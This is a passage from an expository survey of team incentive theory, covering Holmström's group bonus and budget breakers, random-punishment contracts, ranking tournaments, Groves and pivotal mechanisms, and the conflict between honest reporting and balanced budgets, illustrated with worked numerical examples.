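| A, if conditions favour A | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| A, if conditions favour B | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| B, if conditions favour B | 7.5% | 15% | 22.5% |

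Project B cannot succeed if conditions favour project A. Without further information, A is the better choice. Each author who works on A raises its chance of success by 18 percentage points on average. That increase is worth 9 to the author, who gives up 8 by working, so both authors work.

Now suppose that only one author learns that conditions favour B. If she tells her colleague, they switch to B, but neither works, because work would add only 7.5 to the output. Each then gets 3.75 on average. If she says nothing, her colleague works on A, believing it is promising. She does no work and gets 6, while her colleague also gets 6 but has spent 8. Total value falls from 7.5 to 4. If both have seen the evidence and keep quiet, neither works, and they have a 6 per cent chance of success on A instead of 7.5 per cent on B. An earlier draft by Blanes i Vidal and Möller describes this possibility,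 in which a team keeps its first choice although every member privately knows that another project is better.

The remedy is to reward dissent. If an author who alone produces evidence for B receives all of B's output, she gets 7.5 by revealing the evidence and only 6 by hiding it. Members can't raise false alarms to win the reward, because the model assumes that they can hide evidence but not invent it. However, the team can't give her more than the whole output, and this may not be enough when a colleague's effort matters a great deal and B is only slightly better than A. The best arrangement may then be biased towards the project the team first preferred, with uninformed members working harder on it than they should.

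In a larger team, each member has more colleagues to keep motivated and so more reason to hide bad news, but there is also a greater chance that a colleague has the same evidence and will reveal it. When the team rewards dissent, the second effect can outweigh the first, and a larger team may then make the best choices where a smaller one would not. Each member's share of the output must still be large enough to make work worthwhile, so free riding limits how far a team can grow.

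With fixed equal shares, members of a larger team have more reason to withhold evidence. A member's silence matters only when nobody else has the evidence, and it then keeps more people working than it would in a smaller team. With the chances of success in the example, members of a two-person team would reveal the evidence only if B were at least twice as promising as A when conditions favour B. In a three-person team, B would have to be at least three times as promising.

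Open disagreement can instead increase effort. *The Disagreement Dividend* (2023) considers two engineers who want the same product to succeed but believe in different technologies. Both work harder at first than a like-minded pair would, and their extra work helps show which technology is better. *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (2025) similarly finds that a member who doubts a colleague's favourite technology works harder in the hope of persuading the colleague to switch. The co-author with bad news about A can't hope for a switch to B, because neither author would find B worth working on.

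## Schemes that restore efficient effort and what they require

Holmström's theorem applies to teams that pay out exactly what they produce. In the same 1982 paper, he proposed that the team forfeit the money when output is too low. Other economists have kept payouts equal to output and dropped other assumptions, such as that members are indifferent to risk or can't see each other work.

### A bonus for reaching the target

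Holmström's group bonus pays each member a fixed amount if the team produces at least as much as it would with efficient effort, and nothing otherwise. Border notes that efficient effort is then an equilibrium, provided each bonus more than compensates the member for that effort. The team can afford such bonuses because efficient effort leaves a surplus.

In the equal-shares example, two members who each make an effort of 1 produce 200, at a cost of 50 each. Suppose each member instead receives a bonus of 100 if output reaches 200, and nothing otherwise. If Anna makes an effort of 1, Ben must do the same to earn his bonus, which leaves him 50 ahead. If he does any less he gets no pay, so his best alternative is to do nothing and end up with zero. Working harder than 1 would cost him more without raising his pay. Members gained by cutting back under equal shares, but a member who cuts back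 by one hundredth under the group bonus saves about 1 and loses 100.

Ten members would need a target of 1,000, and bonuses of 100 each would still be enough. *階層組織の失敗* (鵜野, 2024), a Japanese review of the debate about this scheme, points out that the size of the team makes no difference as long as luck doesn't affect output. The designer has to know the right target and see the joint output, but nobody has to watch anyone work.

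### Why the forfeited output should go to an outsider

Suppose Ben cuts back slightly and output is 199. Neither member should now be paid, but both would rather share the 199 than throw it away. If they expect to share it, they are back to equal shares and will both cut back. The threat of losing everything isn't credible because only the members could carry it out, and they would hurt themselves by doing so.

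Holmström proposes promising the output to someone outside the team whenever the team misses its target. This outsider, called the budget breaker, has no reason to give the 199 back. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about contracts in general. A fine paid to a third party only moves money from one person to another, so cancelling it would not create a gain for everyone to share.

Holmström's outside owner therefore only has to collect the output when the team falls short, whereas Alchian and Demsetz's owner supervises the workers. Holmström's owner should stay out of production, because an owner whose work affected output would be one more member with a reason to cut back on effort. On this account, firms with outside owners have an advantage over partnerships because they can enforce group penalties, even if they are no better at monitoring.

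### Other outcomes under the same bonus

Efficient effort is one equilibrium, but both members doing nothing is another. If Anna does nothing, Ben would have to make an effort of 2 to reach the target alone. That would cost him 200 for a bonus of 100, so he does nothing either. Two people who can talk should be able to avoid this, since both prefer gaining 50 to gaining nothing. It is harder in a large team, where each member has to trust many more colleagues.

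The members can also reach the target with an unfair division of the work. If Ben's effort is only 0.6, Anna can make up for it with 1.4. This costs her 98, just less than her bonus, so she accepts. The surplus is then 84 instead of 100. Smaller bonuses limit how much work Ben can shift to her. With bonuses of 60, neither member will make an effort above about 1.1, so the other can't go below about 0.9. But the outsider then keeps 80 even when the team succeeds, unless the members have sold that right in advance.

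The earlier scheme, in which each member receives the entire output minus a fixed fee, avoids both problems because an effort of 1 is best for each member whatever the others do. But in a team of ten the fee has to be 900. If a member's colleagues all did no work, that member would produce 100 and owe the outsider 800, a risk few employees could take. Under the group bonus, members never have to pay in, although their effort can go unrewarded.

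### The owner's interest in a miss

An owner who collects the forfeited output does best when the team fails. If two members produce the target of 200 and each receives a bonus of 100, the owner gets nothing. The owner could secretly offer Ben 101 to stop just short of the target. Output would be 199, and the owner would keep 98 after paying Ben. Anna would be paid nothing for her work, so if she expects this, she won't work. In a team of ten with the same bonuses, output would be 999 and the owner would keep 898, because one bribe of 101 replaces ten bonuses.

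Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) raised this objection in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* and saw it as a reason why firms still pay for supervision when a group bonus would apparently make it unnecessary. The objection also applies to the scheme with fixed fees. If one of two members lets output fall by 10, the outsider gains 10, while the member loses 10 in pay but saves 9.5 in effort. The member is only 0.5 worse off, so a bribe of 1 from the outsider would be enough.

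Martin Gaynor replied in a 1989 article that 鵜野 summarises that members could protect themselves. If luck doesn't affect output, the team misses its target only when somebody shirks, and under the group bonus nobody has a reason to shirk without a bribe. Members who see a missed target can therefore conclude that the owner cheated, and fire the owner. Competition from people willing to do the owner's job for less would have a similar effect. Alternatively, the team could pay the outsider a fixed fee, say 10 out of the 200, whatever the output, so that the outsider would gain nothing from a missed target.

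Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller replied to Gaynor in 1992. They argued that employees can rarely fire a firm's owner, and that if they could, they would use this power to get the forfeited output back, so the threat would again lack credibility. An outsider on a fixed fee has no reason to bribe anyone, but also has little reason to check carefully whether the team reached its target. Somebody must still receive the forfeited output, and even a charity would gain by bribing a member to shirk. Concern for reputation may not help either, because an owner about to retire has little to lose by cheating.

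Hammond and Miller also doubted that employees can always tell whether they have reached the target. They cited a bonus plan that the chemical company Du Pont introduced in its fibres division in 1988. Employees received no bonus if profits fell below 80 per cent of the target. A union representative worried that managers would write down the value of assets and so wipe out the profit, and asked how employees could check the figures.

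Andolfatto and Nosal (1997), in *Optimal Team Contracts*, defended Holmström's scheme on different grounds. They showed that Eswaran and Kotwal's criticism fails if secret deals have to satisfy the same incentive conditions as the official contract. A secret deal is hard to enforce. If the owner pays Ben 101 in advance, Ben can keep the money and still earn his bonus. If the owner promises to pay him afterwards but doesn't, Ben can't go to court.

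This is a good answer to the problem of bribery, but an owner or anyone else who controls a firm's books, supplies or machines can make a team miss its target without a deal with any of its members. The Du Pont representative, for example, was worried about the accounts. The group bonus is therefore most convincing where the person who gains when the team misses its target has no influence over production or over how the team measures output.

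### Luck and limited wealth

When luck affects output, hard-working members sometimes miss the target, and the bonus has to be large enough to make a slightly better chance of success worth the extra effort. Suppose luck adds or subtracts up to 40 in the two-member example, with every amount in that range equally likely. A target of 180 and a bonus of 80 for each member restore efficient effort. If both members work efficiently, they succeed three times in four and each receives 60 on average, which covers the cost of 50. An extra hundredth of effort raises the chance of success by one eightieth, which is worth 1 to the member and equals the cost of that effort.

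If luck adds or subtracts up to 100, the bonuses have to be 200 each. With a target of 220, the members succeed two times in five, and each time they do, the outsider owes them 400, although output is never more than 300. The outsider still profits on average, because output averages 200 and pay averages 160. But besides collecting what the team forfeits, the outsider now has to be rich enough to pay out more than the team produced, and members have to believe they will be paid. For ten members and the same amount of luck, the bonuses would total 2,000 on an output of about 1,000.

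Members who dislike risk would want extra pay to accept such a gamble. A firm can reduce the risk by letting the bonus rise gradually with profit, as Du Pont did above its target, but this brings back free riding. 鵜野 gives the example of a marketing specialist in the fibres division who saves $10,000 on advertising. If half of the saving goes into a bonus pool for 20,000 employees, she receives 25 cents.

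### The group bonus and private aims

Differences in members' private aims cause little difficulty here. Suppose again that Anna and Ben can each add 100 by working on the team's project or instead pursue a private aim worth 60. No balanced rule could keep both of them, but a bonus of 100 each, paid only if output reaches 200, can, because anyone who left would give up 100 to gain 60. The designer doesn't need to know whose aim is worth more, because if it is efficient for both to work, each aim must be worth less than 100, and equal bonuses are enough.

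The bonus can also prevent a team from choosing the wrong project. Earlier, Anna preferred an elegant product worth 150 to a plain one worth 200 because she would enjoy building it. With a target of 200, the elegant product would earn her nothing. But the designer has to know that 200 is possible and worth the effort. If Ben's private aim were worth 120, he should pursue it, and a target of 200 would be a mistake.

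Hostility is more dangerous, because one member can now cost a colleague an entire bonus. Suppose Ben's private aim is worth 60 to him. If he leaves the project to pursue it, he loses a net 40 and Anna loses 100. He will leave if each dollar she receives bothers him more than losing 40 cents of his own.

### Random punishments

A team whose members dislike risk may be able to restore efficient effort without an outsider. Rasmusen (1987) describes two contracts that punish randomly chosen members when output falls short, whether or not they caused the shortfall. A "scapegoat" contract fines one member, and the others share the output and the fine. A "massacre" contract fines everybody except one member, who receives all the fines and the whole output.

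In the equal-shares example with four members, each receives 100 and has a net gain of 50 if they all work efficiently. Suppose they dislike risk so much that an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth only about 38 to them, and that they can lose no more than their pay. One member considers stopping work, which would reduce output to 300.

| Contract | What a member who stops work faces | Value of this to the member |
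|---|---|---|
| Scapegoat | 3 chances in 4 of 100, otherwise nothing | 64 |
| Massacre | 1 chance in 4 of 300, otherwise nothing | 27 |

The scapegoat contract fails because a member gets 64 from shirking and only 50 from working. The massacre contract succeeds, even though average pay after a miss is 75 under both contracts. If each member could also lose 100 of their own savings, the scapegoat contract would work too. Rasmusen proved that, for identical members, the massacre contract works whenever any balanced contract does, because it is the riskiest contract with the same average pay.

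The scheme requires all four members to dislike risk, because one who didn't would value the lottery at 75 and stop working. Differences in private aims matter less if the designer knows about them, since the contract can give a member who is more tempted to shirk a larger share or a harsher punishment. Luck is a more serious problem because it would ruin people who had done nothing wrong.

The members must also commit to the lottery. If the team misses its target, they would all prefer to cancel the lottery before the draw and share the output. Rasmusen suggested holding the draw immediately, or between the work and its results. Anyone who objected then would reveal that they had shirked, because the lottery cannot hurt a team that has worked properly. Once the draw is over, the winners will refuse to cancel it. Andolfatto and Nosal found that this solution depends on rather extreme assumptions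 about which individual actions can be verified when somebody tries to renegotiate. Under weaker assumptions, efficient balanced contracts are again impossible.

### Output that shows who did not shirk

A team can do without an outsider or a lottery if a shortfall in output shows that a particular member isn't to blame. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each either work, at a cost of 40, or stay at home. Anna and Ben each add 50 to output by working and Clara adds 60, so output is 160 when all three work. If output falls to 110, the designer can tell that Clara worked and that either Anna or Ben stayed at home, but not which of them it was.

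The rule can therefore pay Anna and Ben nothing in this case and give Clara the whole 110. If output falls to 100, Clara must have stayed at home, so she gets nothing and the others get 50 each. When everyone works, Anna and Ben get 50 each and Clara gets 60. Anyone who stays at home saves 40 but loses at least 50. The budget always balances, and nobody has to pay in.

This is why balanced rules can work in most teams whose members choose from a short list of effort levels, as Legros and Matthews found. Designing such a rule requires knowing exactly what each person contributes, but members' private aims don't have to be equal in value. Anna's and Ben's aims could be worth anything up to 50.

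Clara, however, is now in the same position as the outside owner. Her pay rises from 60 to 110 if Anna or Ben stays at home. Anna gains only 10 by working, so Clara could offer her 11 to stay at home and still gain 39. Eswaran and Kotwal's objection can therefore apply inside a team, wherever one member receives what another forfeits.

Even when luck affects output, the results can provide evidence about who shirked, as with the slow waiter and the careless cook. Legros and Matsushima (1992), in *Efficiency in partnerships*, studied when that evidence is good enough for a balanced rule. Suppose a project can be excellent (worth 200), fair (worth 100) or a failure (worth nothing), and that working costs each of two members 15.

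| | Excellent | Fair | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Only Ben works | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Only Anna works | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Suppose Anna and Ben each save 15 by shirking, but this costs their team 20 on average. Under equal shares, the one who shirks bears only 10 of that loss, so both shirk. However, Anna's shirking can turn an excellent result into a fair one, while Ben's can turn a fair result into a failure. Suppose they still share equally, but Anna also pays Ben 18 after a fair result, and Ben pays Anna 12 after an excellent result or a failure. When both work, these payments cancel out on average. If one of them shirks, that person pays the other an extra 6 on average. Shirking now loses each of them 16, more than the 15 it saves, so neither gains by shirking when the other works.

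Larger payments could offset larger private aims, but the members would need to know the probabilities and be able to bear the losses. If a lapse by either member changed the three probabilities in the same way, no payments between them could discourage both members from lapsing.

### Rare lapses on purpose

When effort varies smoothly and nothing in the output clears anyone, the random efforts and large fines that Legros studied can still bring a team close to efficiency. In the version that Legros and Matthews set out in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships* (1993), one member occasionally does the wrong thing on purpose. The two-member equal-shares example illustrates the idea. Anna normally makes an effort of 1, but one time in a hundred, chosen at random, she does nothing. The members divide the output as follows:

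- If output is 200, each receives 100, and anything above 200 goes to Anna.
- If output is at least 100 but below 200, Anna receives 50 and Ben the rest.
- If output is below 100, Anna keeps it all and Ben pays her a fine of 5,000.

Anna is 50 ahead whether she works fully or not at all, so she is willing to leave the choice to chance. Ben would usually gain by cutting back a little, because he would then receive almost 150 instead of 100. But if he cuts back on a day when Anna is idle, output falls below 100, which could not happen if he had made an effort of 1. Cutting back gains him at most 49.5 on average and loses him 50.5, so he works.

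The average surplus is 99.5 out of a possible 100. If Anna is idle only one time in a thousand, the surplus rises to 99.95, but the fine then has to be about 50,000. Ben has to be able to pay the fine, even though he never does in equilibrium.

This rule fails when members have aims the designer doesn't know about, because it must leave Anna exactly as well off idle as working. If a free day is worth one dollar more to her than the designer thinks, she will never work.

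### Working in sequence

In many teams, people work one after another and can see what their predecessors did. Strausz (1999), in *Efficiency in sequential partnerships*, found that a balanced rule can make efficient production the only equilibrium outcome in such a team. A member who sees that a predecessor shirked exposes the predecessor by changing the final output, without having to report them.

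Suppose Anna works first in the equal-shares example and Ben sees her effort before choosing his own. If output is 200, Anna receives 140 and Ben 60. If it is 100, Anna receives 90 and Ben 10. If it is any other amount, Anna receives all of it.

If Anna makes an effort of 1, Ben can finish the job at a cost of 50 and be 10 ahead, or do nothing and also be 10 ahead, so he is just willing to finish. If she makes an effort of only 0.9, reaching 200 would cost him 60.5, which is more than he would be paid. Topping up the output to 100 costs him just 0.5, so he does that instead. Anna has saved 9.5, but her pay falls by 50. (If she pays Ben 40 before they start, each ends up 50 ahead when both work properly.)

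Strausz's own rule also works when members observe their predecessors imperfectly, doesn't need unlimited fines, and withstands renegotiation and sabotage. The simple rule above is more fragile. If the work is slightly harder for Ben than the designer believes, or he has something slightly better to do, he will stop at 100 even when Anna has done her part.

Hidden information is a problem for the original schemes too. According to *How to share it out*, if only one member knows how productive the project is, that member would exaggerate its productivity under both Strausz's rule and Legros and Matthews's.

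### One member who sees another

Miller's result for teams of three or more needs only one observer. Suppose Anna can see Ben's effort, nobody can see hers or Clara's, and efficient effort would produce 300, or 100 for each of them. If output is 290 instead, the following rule works:

| Anna's report | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben cut back | 90 | 90 | 110 |
| Ben did not cut back | 90 | 110 | 90 |

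Anna receives 90 whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie. If she tells the truth, whoever cut back loses 10 in pay and saves effort worth only 9.5. The scheme needs the third person to receive the lost 10.

The rule makes each person bear the full loss they cause, so it suits members with very different private aims, provided the designer knows the efficient output. It doesn't account for how members feel about each other. Anna loses nothing by making a false report, so she can use one to protect a friend or blame an enemy. Ben would gain 20 from a false report and could share some of that with her.

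### Several products

Output can also reveal more about individuals when the team makes more than one product. In *Efficient Tournaments within Teams* (2009), Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer report Marco Battaglini's 2006 result that efficiency is possible with a balanced budget if the average number of separate choices per member is lower than the number of different products.

Suppose Anna and Ben run a bakery. Each unit of Anna's effort adds 80 to bread sales and 20 to cake sales, and each unit of Ben's adds 20 to bread sales and 80 to cake sales. Anna receives four thirds of bread sales minus one third of cake sales, and Ben receives four thirds of cake sales minus one third of bread sales. Their pay adds up to the bakery's total sales. An extra unit of Anna's effort raises her pay by 100 and leaves Ben's unchanged, and an extra unit of Ben's raises his pay by 100 and leaves hers unchanged.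 This is possible because each person's effort can be worked out from the two sales figures.

Each member gets the full value of their own work, so they will divide their time efficiently between the bakery and their private aims, even if the designer knows nothing about those aims. But if they can also choose how to split their baking time between bread and cakes, each member makes two choices, and two products no longer satisfy Battaglini's condition. If Ben loves making cakes, the designer can't tell from sales figures alone whether he is baking too many cakes or Anna too few loaves.

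### Ranking the partners

Most partnerships can't measure effort, but they may have a rough idea of who works hardest. Gershkov and colleagues suppose that two partners can verify a noisy ranking of their efforts and give the winner a larger share of the output. If the partners' efforts are a and b, the first comes out on top with probability

aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ),

where r measures how accurate the ranking is. In the equal-shares example, both partners make the efficient effort if the winner's share is

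s = (1 + r) / 2r.

| Accuracy, r | Chance that a partner who works twice as hard comes first | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 150% |
| 1 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% |

When r is 2, an extra hundredth of effort adds 1 to output, of which the partner expects to receive half. It also raises the partner's chance of winning by half a percentage point. Because winning is worth 100 more than losing, this adds another 0.5, which offsets the half of the extra output lost to sharing. The total gain of 1 equals the cost of the effort.

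A less accurate ranking requires a larger prize. If the accuracy, r, is below 1, the loser has to pay money in, which partners with limited liability can't be made to do. But if r is above 5 in this example, the winner's share is so close to a half that a partner may do better to work less and accept second place. In a team of ten with r equal to 2, the winner should receive 55 per cent and the others 5 per cent each.

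Gershkov and colleagues suggest that this is why partners tend to have the same speciality, since similar people are easier to rank. The figures they cite only partly fit this explanation. The 100 largest law firms were all partnerships, but only 18 per cent of the largest architecture firms were, although architects should also be able to judge one another's work.

A ranking scheme never requires anyone to throw output away, and no outsider profits from a failure. It does require a ranking that members accept and can't easily manipulate. Schemes with large prizes, such as the one at an accuracy of 1, where the winner takes everything, suit only people who don't mind risk.

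In that case, a partner who makes 60 per cent of the total effort has a 60 per cent chance of receiving the whole output, so their average pay equals their contribution. Each partner then makes the efficient effort whatever their private aims are worth, and the designer doesn't need to know what they are worth. This requires output to be the sum of the contributions and the ranking to have exactly the right accuracy.

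In other cases, partners with different costs need different prizes. Gershkov and colleagues show how to calculate these prizes, but they couldn't find a way to get partners to agree on them once they knew their own strengths. Whoever makes the proposal gains by raising their own prize and lowering the other's. Partners could agree on the prizes beforehand, when neither knows who will be better at what.

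Efficient effort is harder to restore when members have private information. In *How to share it out*, a doctor who leads a medical team may know more than the nurses about how difficult a case is, and could blame a bad result on the patient's condition. A ranking can still produce honest reports and efficient effort if the winner's prize depends on both the leader's report and the result. For example, with two identical members and a ranking accuracy of 2, the winner receives a quarter of the actual output plus half of the output implied by the report. The method also works if several identical members each have some private information, but it generally fails if the members differ and more than one has private information.

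## Schemes for members whose goals and information are hidden

Most of the schemes described so far work only if the designer knows what each member gives up to do the work and how much that work adds to output. A designer who doesn't know can ask, but members may gain by lying. When Anna's private aim was worth 30 and Ben's 60, they stayed on the project for 35 and 65 per cent of an output of 200. If the designer sets the shares by asking what the aims are worth, Anna can say hers is worth 38 and hold out for 39 per cent. Ben would still stay, and she would get 78 instead of 70. If Ben exaggerates too, their claims may add up to more than 100, and the designer may wrongly conclude that no split can keep them both.

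### Paying each unit for the results of the others

In 1973, Groves solved the harder case of a firm with a head and several largely independent units, such as plants that make different products. Each manager knows the conditions at their own plant, but the head doesn't. The managers send messages to the head, who makes a decision that affects every plant, and each manager then decides how to run their own plant. A plant's profit depends only on local conditions, its manager's decision and the head's.

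Say the head has 12 engineers to divide between a northern and a southern plant. A plant with k engineers earns

ak − k²/2

thousand dollars, and only its manager knows a, which is 20 in the north and 16 in the south. The head divides the engineers so that total profit would be highest if the reports were true.

| Northern manager's report | Engineers, north and south | Northern profit | Southern profit | Total |
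|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (true) | 8 and 4 | 128 | 56 | 184 |
| 24 (exaggerated) | 10 and 2 | 150 | 30 | 180 |

If managers care only about their own plant's profit, the northern manager will exaggerate. This gains the northern plant 22 and loses the southern plant 26. Groves's remedy is to give each manager

own plant's profit + the profits the head expects from the other plants, given the messages − a fixed charge.

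With a fixed charge of 100, the northern manager gets 84 by telling the truth and 80 by exaggerating. The two extra engineers now cost this manager the 26 they would have earned in the south. Groves therefore interprets the payments as prices for the resource, and these prices generally differ between plants.

The rule works because each manager's total is the whole firm's expected profit minus a constant, so each manager wants the head to make the best decision for the firm and has no reason to mislead. Managers also keep every dollar their own plant earns, so they want to run it well. The head can calculate the payments from the messages alone, without checking whether the messages are accurate.

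Profit sharing also gets honest messages from Groves's managers, who don't mind effort. But the advantage of his other rule is that a manager's pay depends on what colleagues report, not on how well those colleagues later run their plants.

Groves proved that accurate messages and good decisions form a Nash equilibrium if conditions at the different plants are independent. To see why independence matters, suppose both plants sell in the same market and the southern manager's message leaves the head unsure of the southern plant's prospects. An optimistic report from the north would then make the head expect more from the south as well, which would raise the northern manager's payment.

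As with profit sharing, Groves set no limit on total pay. In the example, each manager receives 184 before the fixed charge, but the firm earns only 184 in total. The head can set the charges to cover the difference on average, but they will sometimes bring in too much and sometimes too little.

### Pivotal payments

The charge can vary with what the other members report, as long as a member's own report can't change it. One version uses pivotal payments, where a member pays only if their report changes the group's decision, and the payment equals the others' loss from that change.

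Suppose Anna values a project at 50, Ben values it at 30, and Clara would pay 60 to avoid it. The values sum to 20, so going ahead is efficient.

| Member | Value of the project | Sum of the others' values | Payment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | −30 | 30 | 20 |
| Ben | 30 | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| Clara | −60 | 80 | 0 | −60 |

Without Anna, the others would reject the project because it is worth −30 to them together, so she pays 30. Ben pays 10 for the same reason. Clara pays nothing because the project goes ahead despite her opposition.

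Anna can't gain by lying. If she claims any value above 30, she gets the project and pays 30, and if she claims less than 30, she loses a project that would have left her 20 ahead. Clara could stop the project by claiming −90, but she would then have to pay 80 to avoid a loss of 60. Telling the truth is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each member's best choice whatever the others claim. This is a stronger property than a Nash equilibrium.

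The 40 that Anna and Ben pay has to leave the team, so the three members together end up 20 worse off than if they had never considered the project. If the team instead refunded the money equally, about 13 each, Clara and Anna would both have a reason to lie. If Clara claimed −79, the project would still go ahead, but Anna's payment would rise to 49 and Ben's to 29, and Clara's refund would double to 26. If Anna claimed 31 instead of 50, Ben's payment would rise from 10 to 29, and she would collect a third of the increase.

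Even with a refund, Clara would rather leave the team if that spared her the project. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, state that members still have a reason to take part under pivotal payments. This is true of members who can't escape the decision, since Clara loses 60 whether or not she reports, but it doesn't help a team whose members can leave.

To keep Clara, the designer could drop the charges and pay each member the sum of the others' values when the project goes ahead. Clara would receive 80, Anna would still pay 30 and Ben 10, and each would be 20 ahead. The designer would then be 40 short. Even a small charge could drive Clara away, because it can't depend on her own report. If her value had been −79, she would have been only 1 ahead before the charge, and a charge of 2 would have made her leave.

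Members can also lie together. If Anna and Ben each claim 61, neither claim changes the decision on its own, so they pay nothing for the project. This is risky if they don't know how strongly Clara objects. Had her value been −110, they would have paid 98 between them for a project worth 80 to them. Green and Laffont proved that no scheme that makes honesty a dominant strategy and always leads to the efficient decision can prevent such collusion, even among groups of one particular size only. However, a small group's expected gain from colluding shrinks as the total number of members grows.

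### Why honest reports and a balanced budget conflict

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that every scheme that makes honesty a dominant strategy and produces efficient decisions belongs to the class Groves proposed. Any formula that returns the money while preserving both properties must therefore give each member a net benefit equal to the whole surplus plus an amount that depends only on the other members' reports.

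For two members, the contradiction takes only a few lines. Let Anna's value be a and Ben's b, and let S(a, b) be the surplus, which is a + b if the project goes ahead and zero if it doesn't. Anna receives S plus an amount f(b), and Ben receives S plus an amount g(a). A balanced budget means that they receive S in total, so

f(b) + g(a) = −S(a, b)

for every possible pair of values. Now consider the cases in which each value is either 30 or −10. The surplus is 60 if both are 30, 20 if only one is, and zero if neither is. Adding the equations for the first and last cases gives

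f(30) + g(30) + f(−10) + g(−10) = −60.

Adding the equations for the two mixed cases gives −40 for the same four terms. No amounts can satisfy both, so the budget can't always balance. Green and Laffont credit the general result to Leonid Hurwicz, Mark Walker and their own earlier work, which proved it in various settings.

The result has exceptions. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, note that a balanced scheme exists when members' benefits follow a particular quadratic formula. D'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms*, found that one also exists when each member has only two possible values. In that case, schemes outside the class used in the argument above are also available.

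A group can also keep the budget balanced if it accepts an occasional wrong decision. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (Mishra and Sharma, 2016) presents such a scheme for giving a single object to whoever values it most. Honesty is a dominant strategy, all the money stays in the group, and with 14 or more people the object goes to the right person more than 99 per cent of the time. The result is for allocating one object, so it may not apply to a team whose members share the consequences of one decision.

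### A balanced scheme with a weaker kind of honesty

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme balances the budget by requiring only that honesty be each member's best choice on average, given what the member believes about the others and provided the others are honest. Economists call this a Bayesian equilibrium.

For example, a project might be worth either 50 or 20 to Anna and cost Ben either 10 or 46 in disrupted work. The two possibilities are equally likely for each person, and each knows only their own figure. Going ahead is efficient unless Anna's benefit is 20 and Ben's cost is 46.

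If Anna reports 50 instead of 20, the project goes ahead even when Ben's cost is 46, which costs him 23 on average. She therefore pays him 23 whenever she reports 50. If Ben reports a cost of 10 instead of 46, the project goes ahead even when it is worth only 20 to Anna, which benefits her by 10 on average. She therefore pays him 10 whenever he reports 10. The budget always balances, because Ben receives everything Anna pays.

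Anna and Ben now both do better by reporting honestly. If the project is worth 50 to Anna, reporting 20 would save her 23, but she would lose the project half the time, for an average loss of 25. If it is worth 20 to her, reporting 50 would cost her 23 and gain her only 10. If Ben's cost is low, overstating it would lose him 10 in pay and spare him only 5 of disruption on average. If his cost is high, understating it would gain him 10 and cost him 23.

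The calculation depends on what members believe. If the project is worth 50 to Anna and she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Ben's cost is low, she expects to lose only 20 by reporting a value of 20. She still saves 23, so she lies. The designer therefore has to know the members' beliefs.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's basic scheme also assumes that members can infer nothing about the others' values from their own. They showed that a weaker condition on beliefs is enough when there are finitely many possible values. A later survey, *Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* by d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, concludes that one can "nearly always" combine a Groves scheme with a second scheme that only balances the budget. With two members, however, no suitable scheme exists for some beliefs.

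Common shocks make the dependence on beliefs more serious because one event can change everyone's values at once. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, extended the balanced scheme to this case, but found that efficiency conflicts with a balanced budget when the scheme must meet even a weak robustness requirement.

### Members who are free to leave

Ben may still refuse to join the balanced scheme. When his cost is 46, the project goes ahead half the time and he then receives 23, so he expects to lose 11.50. Anna could pay him a fixed sum to join. But when the project is worth only 20 to her, she expects to gain 5, so she would leave if she had to pay him more than that.

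No other balanced scheme would keep both Anna and Ben in the team and always lead to the right decision. If the project is worth 50 to Anna, she can claim it is worth 20 and still get it half the time. She will therefore be honest only if she expects to gain at least 15 more than she would if it were worth 20, which is half of the 30 difference in value. By the same reasoning, Ben must expect to gain at least 18 more when his cost is 10 than when it is 46. Each of these extra gains is needed half the time, so together they require at least 16.50 on average. The project's average surplus is only 13.50, so somebody outside the team would have to provide the rest.

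With a high cost of 30 instead of 46, the average surplus would be 17.50, more than the 12.50 that the advantages would take up, so a suitable scheme would exist. Teams are therefore in a better position when the project's gains are large compared with the uncertainty about members' values.

### How this differs from Holmström's theorem

Holmström's theorem also ends with a shortage of money that an outsider can cover.

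Holmström's designer, however, knows everyone's costs but can't tell who cut back, whereas a designer who collects reports knows who said what. That designer can therefore give Anna's payment to Ben, who can't influence it by changing his own report. This is why, when only information is hidden, accepting a Bayesian equilibrium is enough to balance the budget. Holmström's theorem rules out efficiency even when the designer accepts a Nash equilibrium, which requires less than a dominant strategy.

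Green and Laffont also compare many possible combinations of members' values. If the designer knew the values, there would be only one combination and no contradiction. Holmström's proof needs only one combination, and more information about costs or values would not help the designer.

### When both information and effort are hidden

Each of Groves's managers keeps all the profit from their own plant, so even a manager who dislikes work has good reason to do it. But a team that produces a single joint output has no separate profits to hand out.

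In *Optimal Contracts for Teams*, McAfee and McMillan (1991) studied an employer who cannot see members' ability or effort. Under certain conditions, the employer's best contracts pay each member a fixed amount plus a fraction of the team's output. The employer does just as well by observing only the team's total output as by observing each member's contribution.

The reason is easiest to see for a member whose contribution to output doesn't depend on her colleagues' work. Suppose the employer wants to give Anna 60 cents of every dollar she adds. It can pay her 60 per cent of her own output, or 60 per cent of the team's output minus 60 per cent of her colleagues' expected output. Both contracts give her the same average pay and the same reason to work. The second exposes her to her colleagues' luck, but this doesn't matter if she cares only about average pay. If she dislikes risk, the employer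 can gain by monitoring individuals, as Vander Veen (1995) showed in a note also called *Optimal Contracts for Teams*.

McAfee and McMillan concluded that monitoring serves to discipline the monitor, not to stop team members shirking. An owner may well need discipline under contracts like these. If two members each receive 60 per cent of the output, the owner loses 20 cents on every extra dollar and so would gain by holding output down, as would the owner under Holmström's group bonus.

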